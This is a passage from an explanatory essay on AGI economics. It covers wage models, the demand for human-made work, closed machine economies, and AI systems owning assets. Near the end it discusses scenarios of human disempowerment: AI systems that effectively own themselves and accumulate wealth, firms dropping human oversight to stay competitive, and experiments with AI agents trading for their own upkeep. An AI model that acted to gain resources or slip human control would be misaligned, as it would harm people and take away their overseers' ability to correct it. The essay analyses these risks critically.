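| Up to 9% | Grow at twice that rate | Stays above zero |
| 9% to 18% | Grow, but more slowly the faster automation is | Goes to zero |
| More than 18% | Fall to a floor and stay there | Goes to zero |

(Korinek and Suh state that the labor share goes to one in the middle row. But their own formulas have wages growing more slowly than output there, so the share must go to zero.)

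In the business-as-usual scenario, the share of tasks that need people falls by 1% a year and wages grow by about 2% a year, much as they did over the past century. Faster automation would raise wages more quickly up to a point, beyond which the wage gains would shrink.

All of this assumes that some tasks will always be too complex for machines. Korinek and Suh also consider the case in which task complexity has a maximum, because human brains have limited computing power. Machines can then do every task by a definite date, and wages collapse however much people save and invest. In the main AGI scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years, and wages collapse somewhat earlier. In a faster scenario, machines can do everything after five years, and wages collapse after about three. After the collapse, a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital. In the model, people would earn the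 same wage if machines couldn't do any tasks, so the collapse would erase two centuries of wage gains from capital.

In a fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks and wages collapse, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. In about the ninth year, enough capital has accumulated that labor becomes scarce again and wages start to rise. A wage collapse would therefore not prove that human work had permanently lost its value.

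Korinek and Suh's scenarios with lasting wage growth don't contradict Restrepo's model, because they rest on a different assumption about what machines will be able to do. In those scenarios, some tasks always remain too complex for machines, so AGI never arrives. If machines can do everything, the two models predict very similar outcomes for wages.

Wages in these scenarios are those of a typical worker. In an extension, Korinek and Suh let workers differ in the most complex task they can do. A shrinking group at the top can then earn ever more, while everyone else's pay falls to what it costs to rent a machine for the same work. They also calculate how a government could keep wages growing by slowing automation. In their main AGI scenario, the government would start slowing it after about 14 years. This would reduce output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy would lose almost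 all of the output it could have had.

### If machines also do research

The discussion so far has assumed that technology improves only what machines can do. If machines can also do research, every kind of work could become more productive, and wages could rise even after full automation. In Restrepo's version, the amount of compute determines how fast technology advances, and ideas get harder to find as it advances. If compute grows by 20% a year and technology by 10%, output grows by about 30%. The wage in his model is proportional to the level of technology, so it grows by 10% a year, even though labor's share of income still goes to zero.

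Korinek and Suh get a more extreme result, in which output, technology and wages all grow faster and faster until they become infinite at a finite date. The results differ mainly because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, whereas Korinek and Suh let a richer economy build more machines, which do more research and make it richer still. Thompson and colleagues criticize Restrepo's assumption because the cost of producing compute could determine how long the transition takes. Nothing physical can grow to infinity, and Korinek and Suh expect that scarce resources would eventually slow both production and research.

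### When the labor share falls but wages rise

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a falling labor share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them, although people may read its present decline as a warning because the share goes to zero in models of full automation. The average wage equals the labor share times output per worker. Automation lowers the share but raises output per worker, so there is some labor share at which wages are highest. They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, this share depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work.

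A Cobb-Douglas economy with capital of 100 per hour of work illustrates this. Its wage is

wage = labor share × 100^(1 − labor share)

The wage is 3.8 when the labor share is 60%. It rises to a peak of 8.0 at a share of 22%, then falls to 4.0 at 5% and to zero when the share reaches zero. A falling labor share can therefore raise wages for a long time before it lowers them.

Autor and Kausik fitted a more flexible function to data from the United States and eleven other industrialized countries. They estimate that the labor share is above the level that would maximize wages in all twelve. For the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the share (for example, from 60% to 59.4%) raises wages by about 2.4%, and that the falling share accounts for 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other eleven countries combined, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, and they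 estimate that this slowed wage growth.

These estimates deserve caution because they depend on the unit used to measure capital. In the simple formula above, suppose the 100 stands for $100 of capital per hour. Measured in thousands of dollars, the same capital is 0.1, and the formula then implies that wages fall whenever the labor share falls. The function that Autor and Kausik fit has the same problem, since it assumes that technology stays the same when the labor share changes, and what counts as the same technology depends on the unit. Their theorem shows that wages can rise while the labor share falls, but how far today's economies are from the peak is much less certain.

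### Two thresholds for the elasticity of substitution

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) derives more exact conditions for when each of these happens. The paper mainly studies how AI and longer lives affect saving and birth rates, but it also analyzes wages. In its model, output depends on physical capital, with exponent α, and on a combination of human labor and AI, with exponent 1 − α. The elasticity of substitution between labor and AI is σ.

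Suppose the amount of AI grows by 1% while physical capital and working hours stay the same. If s is AI's share of the income that goes to labor and AI together, then

- output per worker rises by (1 − α) × s percent
- the labor share falls by (1 − 1/σ) × s percent
- the wage changes by the difference between the two.

More AI therefore lowers the labor share if σ is above 1. It lowers the wage only if the labor share falls by more than output per worker rises, which happens when σ is above 1/α. If α is one third, this threshold is 3, so wages rise while the labor share falls for any σ between 1 and 3.

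Yango's main calculation uses an elasticity of 2 and an α of 0.33. Increasing AI by 10% then raises output by 1.4% and the wage by 0.35%, and lowers the labor share by 1%. The published elasticity estimates Yango cites are well below 3, but they describe machines that can't do most jobs.

The threshold depends on α because, as AI grows, people have to share physical capital, such as buildings and power lines, with more machines. It applies only if nobody builds more of this capital. If investors added physical capital until it earned its usual return, as Caselli and Manning assume, more AI would raise the wage at any finite elasticity. The threshold of 3 therefore matters mostly while AI is growing faster than people can build physical capital.

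Investors can't add land in the same way. In an economy that used only land, labor and AI, with an exponent of 0.1 on land, the threshold would stay at 10, far above any estimate for present machines. But in Restrepo's model, compute is a perfect substitute for people in every kind of work, so AGI would exceed any threshold.

### Fixed factors, market power and AI owners

Of the assumptions these models share, constant returns to scale may be the least likely to hold after AGI. It fails if production needs a fixed factor. There is then no lower limit on the price of compute, and wages can keep falling, as in Barnett's argument about land. Korinek and Suh find that a fixed factor with a 10% share of income is enough to reverse wage growth even in their business-as-usual scenario, where there are always tasks that only people can do. Wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years workers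 earn no more than machines. Caselli and Manning also accept that if robots needed some rare earth, its owners could get the gains instead of workers.

Restrepo replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor." But someone who owns no land could lose their wage and get nothing in return.

Market power can lower pay even without a fixed factor. Yango assumes that firms charge about 11% more than their costs, which leaves 90% of revenue for workers and owners of capital. If firms could charge 50% more than their costs, only 67% would be left, and wages would fall by about a quarter if nothing else changed. Caselli and Manning show that their result that some workers must gain still holds if markups are steady, but can fail if markups rise. Autor and Kausik also say that if market power caused the labor share to fall, wages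 would fall too. But in Restrepo's model, a firm that controlled the supply of compute and raised its price would raise the cap on wages, because replacing people would become more expensive. Thompson and colleagues worry more about political power. If the owners of AI companies had enough of it, they might change the rules so that workers no longer earned their marginal product.

Who owns the compute does not directly affect any of these wage formulas, but it greatly affects people's total income. In the planning example, if people own the compute, their average income before machines learn to build is 10, half from wages and half from compute. Afterwards it is 26, of which 25 comes from compute. If AI systems owned the compute and kept the proceeds, people would have only their wage of 1. Korinek and Suh assume that one typical household owns all capital and does all the work, which rules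 this out.

AI owners might even raise wages for a while. If they reinvested all their income, capital in Korinek and Suh's model could grow by 40% a year instead of 18%, so automation could go much faster without making wages fall. People would lose their income from property during that time, and their wages would also fall once machines could do every task.

The table lists the assumption that each result depends on most.

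| Model | Assumption that does the work | Wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | Compute can replace people in all work, and each extra unit adds the same output | Level off at or below the value of the compute that would replace a person, unless technology improves | Goes to zero |
| Caselli and Manning | Labor is the only input that investors can't produce | Average rises if investment goods don't become relatively more expensive | Can rise or fall |
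| Korinek and Suh, complexity without limit | Some tasks always need people, and capital keeps up with automation | Rise forever | Stays above zero, or goes to zero if automation is fast |
| Korinek and Suh, limited complexity | Machines reach the most complex task | Collapse to what a unit of capital earns | Goes to zero |
| Autor and Kausik | The labor share is still above the level at which wages peak | Rise with further automation, up to the peak | Falls |
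| Yango, elasticity between 1 and 3 | AI replaces workers only partly | Rise | Falls |
| Yango, elasticity above 3 | AI replaces workers easily, and physical capital stays fixed | Fall | Falls |

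## Will people keep work because other people want a human to do it?

Some customers care who does the work, whereas the economists in the previous section mostly valued work by its results. For these customers, a machine that produces the same result is not a full replacement, so people could keep jobs that machines do better.

### Preferring a person, and thinking it should be a person

Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling partly because a person painted it. Sports fans want to see the limits of what a human body can do. A dying person may want the company of a being that can feel some of what they are going through, not just recognize it.

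Chess is a good test because machines have been better at it for decades. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov wondered whether anyone would still pay to watch people play. He hoped that people and computers would play as teams, but machines became so strong that it is no longer clear what a human partner would add. Chess between people, however, was more popular by 2022 than at any time since the 1972 world championship. Spectators pay to see people compete, even though anyone who just wants the best move can ask a computer.

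People can also think that a human *ought* to do a job, whatever they would prefer as customers. Many hold this view about sentencing criminals, firing weapons and making life-or-death medical decisions. How long the view lasts will depend on their reasons for it. A good enough machine would satisfy people who object to machine judges because machines make mistakes or can't explain a verdict. No improvement would satisfy people who believe that only a fellow human has the standing to judge someone, though even they might find that belief hard to keep if human judges convicted many more innocent people than machines did.

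Some laws already require a person to do certain work, such as notarizing documents or serving on a jury, and professional licenses have a similar effect. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026, Trammell called these protections "transitional," because he expects more efficient political systems run by AI to outcompete others. This is another selection argument, so it holds only if nobody stops the competition. A more immediate problem is that a law can require a person's signature but little of their time. If machines prepared all the paperwork, a few notaries could sign for a whole city.

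Not every job that might outlast AGI depends on a wish for human work:

| Kind of job | Examples | Why people might keep it | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal service | Nannies, hospice workers, sports coaches | Customers want a person's company or attention | Customers get used to machines |
| Creative work with a known maker | Memoirists, singers, potters | The maker's life or effort is part of what buyers want | Buyers stop caring, or can't tell the difference |
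| Final decisions | Judges, legislators, military commanders | People distrust machines or object on principle | Trust grows, or the law changes |
| Explaining what people want | Project managers, software designers | Clients would rather talk to a person | Clients talk to the AI system directly |
| Rare or varied physical work | Violin makers, plumbers, firefighters | Robots for the job cost too much | General-purpose robots become cheap |

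Plumbers would keep their jobs only while robots were expensive. Nannies, singers and judges could keep theirs even if robots cost almost nothing.

### How human service could take most of the spending

Human service could be a tiny part of what an economy produces and still account for most of its spending. Suppose a household spends $90 of every $100 on machine-made goods and $10 on human service. The goods then become ten times cheaper, but the household buys only three times as many. It now spends $27 on them and the other $73 on human service. The number of people who can provide the service has barely changed, so most of the extra spending goes into higher prices and pay.

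In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that this could happen even if people cared much more about machine-made goods. He represents a consumer's satisfaction as

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human service. However much a person consumes, machine-made goods can never provide more than 10 units of satisfaction, and human service can never provide more than 1. Prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit would bring. If everyone gets one unit of human service, the formula gives these shares:

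| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human service |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

By the tenth unit, more machine-made goods add almost nothing to satisfaction, so their price falls much faster than their quantity grows.

This result depends on people already having as much as they want of everything machines can make. More generally, human service keeps its share of income only if spending on it grows at least as fast as income does. If income grew by 10% a year and spending on human service by 8%, a share of 60% would fall to 24% in fifty years. Spending on human service would still have grown 47-fold, however, and people could earn a living from it as long as they had enough customers to keep their pay above the cost of food and housing.

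### The disagreement between Imas and Trammell

Economist Alex Imas, of the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argues in *What will be scarce?* that spending will shift toward what he calls the relational sector, in which the human is part of what the customer is buying. He accepts that labor's share of income may fall, but expects it to remain substantial.

Imas's main evidence is what happened when earlier machines made goods cheap. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and less than 2% do now. As food got cheaper, people spent more on other things, eventually mostly services. Imas cites an estimate by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain more than three-quarters of such shifts between sectors. The top fifth of American households by income also spend about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and the gap is much larger for eating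 out, entertainment and education. Imas thinks this demand is hard to satisfy because people partly want what others can't have. He also points to Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with more automation and fewer workers, decided that this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas per store.

Trammell grants that human service could take most spending, but expects its share to approach zero. His main reason in the Forethought essay is that people keep inventing other things to buy. Singers still receive almost none of the spending, although an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. People bought new goods such as cars and smartphones instead. Coca-Cola's original drink similarly fell from over 50% of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today.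 Competitors didn't need to copy it exactly, because they could offer customers different drinks.

Human service also takes up the customer's time. Trammell thinks a rich person who prefers driverless taxis wouldn't ride with a human driver even for free. If machines offered astonishing entertainment, people might stop going to the theater at any ticket price, because they would rather spend the evening on what the machines offer. Human service would also compete for people's spending with other things that stay scarce, such as natural beaches, historical artifacts and raw materials. Mining makes up 1.2% of US GDP, slightly more than arts, entertainment and recreation at 1.1%, and wages in the arts sector are less than 0.6% of GDP.

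When Patel interviewed the two economists together, Imas objected that performers were the wrong comparison. Doctors fill out insurance forms and call drug companies, but they also sit with patients and explain what is wrong. If machines did everything else, patients might still pay for the conversation. In his essay, Imas includes care, education, hospitality and therapy in the relational sector, and says that nearly 50 million Americans do such work.

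That figure shows how many people do work with a human side, but not how many customers pay for that side. Parents who pay for a teacher today are also paying for teaching that no machine has been able to do as well. Nobody knows how many of the 50 million would keep their jobs if a machine could do the rest of their work as well as they do. Imas told Patel that these data don't exist, and suggested asking customers what they would pay for a service with and without a person doing each task.

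The spending of today's rich is also weaker evidence than it seems of how people will spend as societies grow richer. Commenting on Imas's essay, Trammell pointed out that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet societies that are now hundreds of times richer still spend close to nothing on them. Rich and poor households today can buy the same range of goods, but growth adds new goods, and AGI would probably add them faster. Imas and Trammell both cite a study by the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households do buy more labor-intensive goods, but that technology has outweighed this effect in recent decades and labor's share of income has fallen. The record so far therefore supports Trammell's view of labor's share, though he takes no position on whether wages would rise or fall.

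### What buyers pay when their own money is at stake

People often say they value human work more. In the survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work. People's judgments of particular works are consistent with this. Columbia Business School describes experiments with 28 images, of which 14 were minor works by famous artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and 14 were AI imitations of their styles. In a pretest, people generally couldn't tell which were which. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that participants still judged art to be more valuable if the description said a human had made it. They valued work less even when the AI had only assisted a human artist.

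The preference for human work is much harder to find when people have to give up money or time for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 Americans read about the first half of a short story by the AI model GPT-4. Half of the participants believed that the acclaimed author Jason Brown had written it, and the other half knew that an AI had. To read the ending, participants could give up part of a 50-cent bonus or spend up to six minutes transcribing text.

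Those who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically differ between readers). But they offered only 0.2 cents less, about 1%, and 0.04 minutes less work to read the ending. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Abel and Johnson found no significant difference in offers even among the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing. Readers made their offers in private, after reading half the story, so the experiment can't show whether they would have chosen an AI story in a bookstore or paid extra for a human one to impress their friends.

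In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether buyers would prefer human work when the AI's work was better. They ran three studies with 1,025 Americans. In the first, 296 people designed simple computer games by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions, and then bid on one another's games. In the second, 180 game developers, graphic designers and content creators designed the games. In the third, 549 other people took part only as buyers. An AI model also designed games on its own, but it got one attempt and couldn't test the result. Buyers could pay up to $1 to play a redesigned game for at least a minute instead of the plain version it came from.

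In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. The professionals' games did better than the amateurs', but worse than the AI's. Telling buyers who had designed a game made no significant difference. Across the studies, the AI's games had an advantage of 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know who had designed them and 6.0 cents when they did. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer didn't help people's games either.

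The human label may be worth more on a physical object. In an experiment that Imas ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid on art prints. They offered 44% more for a human-made print if it was the only copy than if there were many, but only 21% more for an AI-made one. Imas concludes that buyers see AI art as something that anyone could reproduce, even when only one copy exists. (He told Patel that the number of copies made no difference to the price of the AI print, which doesn't match the 21%.)

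These experiments suggest that people will pay for a human connection to a unique object, but perhaps not for human involvement in a minute of cheap entertainment. Every "human" game in Conlon and Schwardmann's market also relied on AI for its code, so buyers were choosing between two mostly machine-made products. None of the experiments involved nurses, teachers or waiters, who do the kind of work that Imas's argument mostly relies on.

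### Whether the preference would last

Restrepo asks whether readers would still insist on a human therapist if an AI knew them perfectly, never got tired and matched the best therapists in the world. He also asks whether they would keep a sick child away from a superior AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Few parents would. Patients go to doctors mainly to get well, so most should accept an AI doctor if its results are sufficiently better. In that case, his cap on wages would apply to doctors and therapists too.

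His question has less force for chess, where spectators pay to see a person play. If no amount of compute could make a machine acceptable, Restrepo's cap wouldn't apply to that work, and rich customers could bid up its pay without limit. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much human work is like chess and how much is like medicine. Imas's doctor combines the two, and might keep a job explaining the machine's diagnosis. That would take fewer doctors, unless patients wanted far more conversation than they get now.

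Tastes can change, too, and some people may come to want art *because* a machine made it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, before designers saw the AI's work, the amateurs expected buyers to pay 9 cents more for their own games than for the AI's, and the professionals expected 17 cents more. As soon as they read the AI's idea, they expected its game to sell for more. This was a belief about quality, not a taste for human work, but it shows how quickly people can stop assuming that humans do something better.

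Imas suggested to Patel that natural selection might instead strengthen the preference for human company, because people who have it are more likely to find a partner and have children. But that would take many generations, whereas an AI system that people talk to every day might change their tastes within years.

Even a lasting preference for human work won't support human workers if machines can pass for them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's third study, buyers who didn't know who had designed a game put the chance that it was a human at 59% when the designer was an AI and 58% when it was a person. Suppose readers would pay $20 for a novel by a person and $10 for one by a machine, but know that machines wrote half the novels sold as human-written. They would then pay about $15 for any novel sold that way, and an author who needed $18 a copy to make a living would have to give up. Certificates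 that a person did the work could help, and Imas lists "provenance certifiers" among the new jobs he expects. Face-to-face work is harder to fake, at least until robots look and sound like people.

### Where the customers' money would come from

People who earn their living by serving one another still need things that machines make. Suppose they earn money only from other people and spend 30% of it on food, energy and other goods from machine owners, who buy nothing from them. If they start with $100, $70 comes back as income in the first round of spending, then $49, $34, $24 and $17. After five rounds their income has fallen by 83%, however much they value one another's work. Patel raised this problem with Imas and Trammell, saying that the human economy is "not a closed loop." Machine owners don't have the same problem, because machines can build and run other machines without hiring people.

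People could still teach and sing for one another after their money ran out, perhaps using a currency of their own. But they would have nothing to offer machine owners in return for food.

Income from outside would stop the decline. If people received 10 from outside in every round, their total income would settle at about 33, where the 30% they spend on machine-made goods equals the 10 coming in. To stay at 100, they would need 30 from outside. In this example, spending on human service makes total income more than three times as large as outside income, but without outside income the total would keep falling.

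The money could come from machine owners who hire people. Suppose there is one owner for every 99 other people, and those 99 all earn the same wage. The owner would have to employ about 30 of them full time, and the rest could work for one another. Working eight-hour days, those 30 would provide about 240 hours of service a day to someone who is awake for 16. This could work if most of them did things that didn't need the owner's attention, such as sewing clothes or tending gardens, or if owners wanted a large staff for prestige. Today's richest people don't seem to spend on this scale. As Patel noted, Mark Zuckerberg pays for martial arts instructors and for dancers at his wife's birthday party, but most of his wealth stays in Meta stock.

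People could instead get the outside income from dividends, if they owned some of the machines, or from public payments, if they could tax those who did. There would then be many more customers, and human service might employ much of the population. But those customers would already have an income before anyone hired them. Imas likewise says that his argument works best for developed countries, where rising incomes can pay for the shift to human service. He is more worried about developing countries, many of which depend on income from making the kinds of goods that machines would make cheap.

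## Can an economy run without human customers?

If people who serve one another need money from machine owners, the owners may have to provide it, because otherwise nobody could buy what their machines make. Imas makes a version of this argument in *‘The ideal number of human employees inside of any company is zero’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), saying that if nobody is working, nobody is buying products. He thinks technology executives miss this because they think about supply and forget demand.

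The argument can mean two things. One is that mass layoffs would reduce spending and cause a slump. The other is that production must ultimately serve human consumption, so an economy without human customers could not exist. Only the second claim could guarantee people a lasting place in the economy, because even a severe slump could be temporary.

### Why a slump might not stop the layoffs

Fortune (2026) describes a Citrini Research scenario for how a slump might start. Companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies respond to weak sales by replacing more workers. Citrini calls the output that AI adds "ghost GDP," because machines spend nothing on discretionary goods.

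Companies might keep replacing workers even if they foresaw the loss of customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which each firm keeps everything it saves by replacing a worker, while most of the lost sales fall on its rivals. Suppose ten equal firms pay $100 in wages for a task that AI can do for $60. Workers spend 80% of their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their pay from new work or benefits. Each replacement then costs the industry $56 in sales (0.8 × 0.7 × $100), but the firm responsible saves $40 and loses only $5.60 of those sales. Every firm therefore automates, whatever the others do, and they all end up $16 worse off per task. A monopolist would keep its workers, because it would lose the whole $56.

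A competing firm therefore has little reason to keep anyone employed just to maintain demand for its products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose taxing each automated task by the amount of sales that rivals lose as a result, $50.40 in this example. They find that a basic income would help support people but would not change firms' incentive to automate.

Their model covers one industry in one period, and its main version assumes that owners spend none of their profits there. In an extension, owners do spend some, but in this example even spending the whole $40 would not replace the lost $56. The $60 paid for AI also leaves the industry, but someone elsewhere in the economy receives it and may spend it on chips, power stations or yachts. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one industry understates the danger, because layoffs anywhere reduce sales everywhere. That is true only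 if the people who receive the money instead of the workers hoard it rather than spend or invest it. If they build data centers with it, demand moves from groceries to data centers instead of falling overall.

If machine owners gave people $100 to buy $100 worth of steel, the owners would get their money back but lose the steel. During a slump, this might cost them almost nothing, because the steel would otherwise go unsold. But in the long run, if the owners could use the steel to build more machines, paying people to be customers would mean giving the steel away.

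### A steel company and a robot company

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander imagines an economy without human customers. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders want to retire, and a mother buys the car to drive her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces its workers and chief executive with machines. An investment fund run by an algorithm buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing without serving any person.

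He reduces this to two companies. One uses mining robots to produce steel, and the other uses steel to produce mining robots. Each sells its product to the other, and neither needs another customer.

Alexander gives no numbers, but simple ones show how the loop could work. Suppose a robot takes 2 tons of steel to build and mines enough ore for 3 tons during its one-year life. A hundred robots yield 300 tons, enough for 150 new robots, which yield 450 tons the next year. The number of robots grows by half every year. If people took a sixth of the steel for their own use, it would grow by only a quarter:

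| Year | Robots if people take no steel | Robots if people take a sixth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 125 |
| 10 | 5,767 | 931 |
| 20 | 332,526 | 8,674 |

In this economy, human consumption uses up steel that could have become robots, so the economy grows fastest without it. But the loop can last only if each robot replaces itself. If good ore ran out and a robot could yield only 2 tons, the number of robots would stay constant. At less than 2 tons, the number would shrink, and extra customers would make it shrink faster.

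### Von Neumann's expanding economy

Economists have had a general version of this loop since the 1930s. The mathematician John von Neumann presented it at Princeton in 1932, and an English translation appeared as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945). The model describes an economy as a list of processes, each of which turns some goods into others over a fixed period. Machines count as goods, and a worn machine is a different good from a new one. Von Neumann asked which processes people would use, at what prices, and how fast the whole economy could grow with its proportions unchanged.

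Von Neumann made these main assumptions:

- Doubling all the inputs of a process doubles its outputs.
- The supply of natural resources and labor can expand without limit.
- People consume only the necessities that workers need, and these count as inputs to production.
- All income beyond those necessities goes back into production.

He also assumed, for mathematical convenience, that every process either uses or makes some of every good. Later economists replaced this assumption with weaker ones, according to HET Website's *Von Neumann System*.

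He proved that such an economy always has an equilibrium, and that its growth rate equals its interest rate. Both rates are 50% in the robot example, because someone who puts 2 tons of steel into a robot gets 3 tons back a year later. The growth rate can be zero or negative if the available processes are unproductive.

The model has no separate group of consumers for whom everyone else produces. Peskin (2019), in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium*, calls this lack of distinction between producers and consumers one of the model's distinctive features. The model includes workers, but their food has the same role as fuel for a machine.

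In this model, a worker can produce more than she consumes and still not be worth employing. Suppose a human miner produces 2.5 tons of steel a year and needs food and other necessities worth 2 tons. Her surplus is 25%, but the same 2 tons invested in a robot would yield 50%. In von Neumann's equilibrium nobody uses a process that earns less than the going interest rate, so nobody would feed the miner in order to employ her.

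The model can't show that a real economy would reinvest everything, because von Neumann assumed that it would. His assumption of unlimited natural resources is also unrealistic. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, drops it by adding a fixed factor such as land or energy. Economists usually call spending on people consumption and spending on machines investment. Korinek treats both as resources that an entity absorbs to maintain itself, improve itself or multiply. Total output is then

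output = resources absorbed by people + resources absorbed by machines

The fixed factor limits how many people and machines the economy can support. Korinek finds that when machines are unproductive, they compete with people for resources, so more machines mean fewer people. More productive machines can let the economy support more people. But an economy with machines and no people is also feasible, and he notes that a machine doesn't need to be conscious to absorb resources.

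Besides robots, a real steel mill needs furnaces, electricity, spare parts, roads and thousands of other goods, each with its own suppliers. Alexander admits he doesn't know whether a whole economy's worth of goods could form a closed loop. They couldn't today, because people do essential work at almost every stage. AGI could by definition do all of that work, so no stage would require a person.

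### Would anyone build such an economy?

Alexander also argues against his own scenario. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to people or to companies that did, so every company should serve human demand directly or indirectly. The ultimate investors should also be human, even if a fund owns a fund that owns a company, though he adds "is this right?" He sees no reason for anyone to finance a closed loop, so he thinks one would form only by accident.

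A reader of the essay objected that nobody can replace the consumer. The reader argued that even if AI made nearly everyone economically obsolete, a few million extremely rich people would still own the first AI systems. This may be right, but only the rich would then remain customers. Businesses could keep producing for human consumers while most people had nothing to spend.

The argument from history covers only how companies started, and they can later serve different customers. A battery maker can switch from family cars to mining trucks if the mines pay more. *When AIs become consumers* argues that companies don't need to care whether their customers are human, and could sell energy, memory and network access to AI systems. But an AI system that buys electricity to do a bakery's accounts still helps people get bread. AI systems would replace human customers only if they bought things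 for purposes that no longer depended on people.

Alexander suggests that this could happen through small errors. If a hundred companies stood between a mine and a human customer, and each slightly misjudged what the next one needed, the mine might end up doing something useless. If each company passed along 99% of what mattered to the customer, only 37% would remain after a hundred steps. But customers can correct such errors by refusing to pay, so the errors need not accumulate.

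#### AI systems that own assets

The claim that investors are ultimately human fails if an AI system can own assets and keep what it earns. Kulveit and colleagues think some AI systems may effectively own themselves. Even without such a system, a person could set up an organization that owns assets but has no human beneficiary, like the AI-run science foundation in Kulveit's example. Alexander imagines a similar charity for mathematical research but expects it to matter little, because people would still direct 99.9% of the money if the charity held 0.1%.

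Those shares could change. Suppose all capital earns 20% a year, the charity reinvests everything, and people spend half of what they earn. The charity's wealth then grows by 20% a year and people's wealth by 10%, so the charity would own half of everything after about 79 years. Korinek likewise lists greater patience as one way for machines to gain resources under ordinary property law. But the charity was presumably founded to produce mathematics, so it would spend some of its income on research. If it spent as large a share of its income on research as people spend on themselves, its share of wealth would stay at 0.1%. A government might also tax it or limit how long it could accumulate wealth.

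An AI system would be a stronger rival to human customers if its goals required ever more resources. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents produced goods, traded and supported one another without any economic instructions. The researchers gave them scarce resources, opportunities to produce and a need for energy to keep operating. The experiments are evidence that AI agents can trade for their own upkeep when their environment requires it. They don't show whether future systems will have such needs in the real economy, or whether anyone will let them own what they produce. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) still consider it an open question what institutions markets with AI agents would need.

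#### Investors and rival states

A closed loop could also form without any AI owner. Alexander is right that few people want steel and robots for their own sake, but investors only need to want a return. In the example, someone who reinvests gets 50% more steel every year. She and her heirs may all plan to spend the proceeds eventually, but the loop will grow for as long as they keep postponing. Any of them could stop and spend the money.

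Governments might have a stronger reason not to stop. If the two columns in the robot table were rival countries, the country whose people took no steel would have 38 times as many robots as the other after twenty years, and could turn some of them into weapons. A government that feared this would have a reason to finance the loop even if none of its citizens wanted more steel. Trammell thinks this kind of race could keep countries growing when they would rather be safer.

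Rich countries have diverted much of their output from consumers to security before. At the height of the Second World War, military spending took up more than a third of US output. Americans still had to do the work, though, and they reduced the spending after the war. AGI could remove the need for human workers, and reducing the spending would depend on whether the rivals could trust each other enough to stop.

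Military production could be said to serve human demand, since people want security. But if human demand includes every use of resources that a government chooses, production can serve it without people having enough to live on. A government could build more and more robots to protect its population while that population was poor.

### How the machine economy might separate from the human one

The writer Forrest Landry describes how businesses might arrive at such an economy through a series of ordinary decisions. Some of the steps have an argument behind them, and others are assumptions:

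| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Companies automate customer service | Argued: it is expensive, and nobody likes dealing with abusive customers |
| Engineers automate sales and marketing, then their own jobs | Argued for sales and marketing, where staff are expensive; assumed for engineering |
| Investors replace executives and own companies that run themselves | Partly argued: executives have no staff left to manage; assumes that AI can run a company and that the law allows it |
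| AI systems choose which businesses to start | Assumed: they find more profitable plans than investors do |
| The share of the economy that serves people's needs falls faster and faster | Assumed |

The early steps require only that people try to save money, not a conspiracy or an AI system with goals of its own. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies might find it hard to stop, because those insisting on close human oversight would make slower and worse decisions than their competitors. They also worry that an economy devoted to AI could stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people depend on.

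The last step matters most, and it doesn't follow from the others. Even when AI systems choose the businesses, human investors still own those businesses and receive the profits. If the investors spent the profits on themselves, or governments taxed them to support everyone else, the automated companies would still be working for human customers. The economies would separate only if the owners reinvested nearly everything or lost control of their property. How secure human shareholdings would be depends on law and power, and we can't infer it from the business decisions Landry describes.

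Even then, the human share need not fall faster and faster. Suppose spending on people grows by 10% a year and the whole economy by 20%. A human share of 50% would drop by about 4 percentage points in the first year, but by less than 1 point in the twentieth. Spending on people would have grown almost sevenfold by then, so people would face only the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, unless land and energy had become very expensive.

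Production requires inputs, processes that at least replace what they use up, and someone or something to direct the output, but it doesn't technically require human customers. Businesses therefore might not always need people to buy from them. This shows only that an economy without human customers is possible. To show that one is likely, someone would have to explain why the owners of the machines would keep reinvesting instead of spending, or how they would lose control of the machines. They would also have to explain why no government would claim enough of the output for its citizens.

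## Would ownership and law keep people in the economy?

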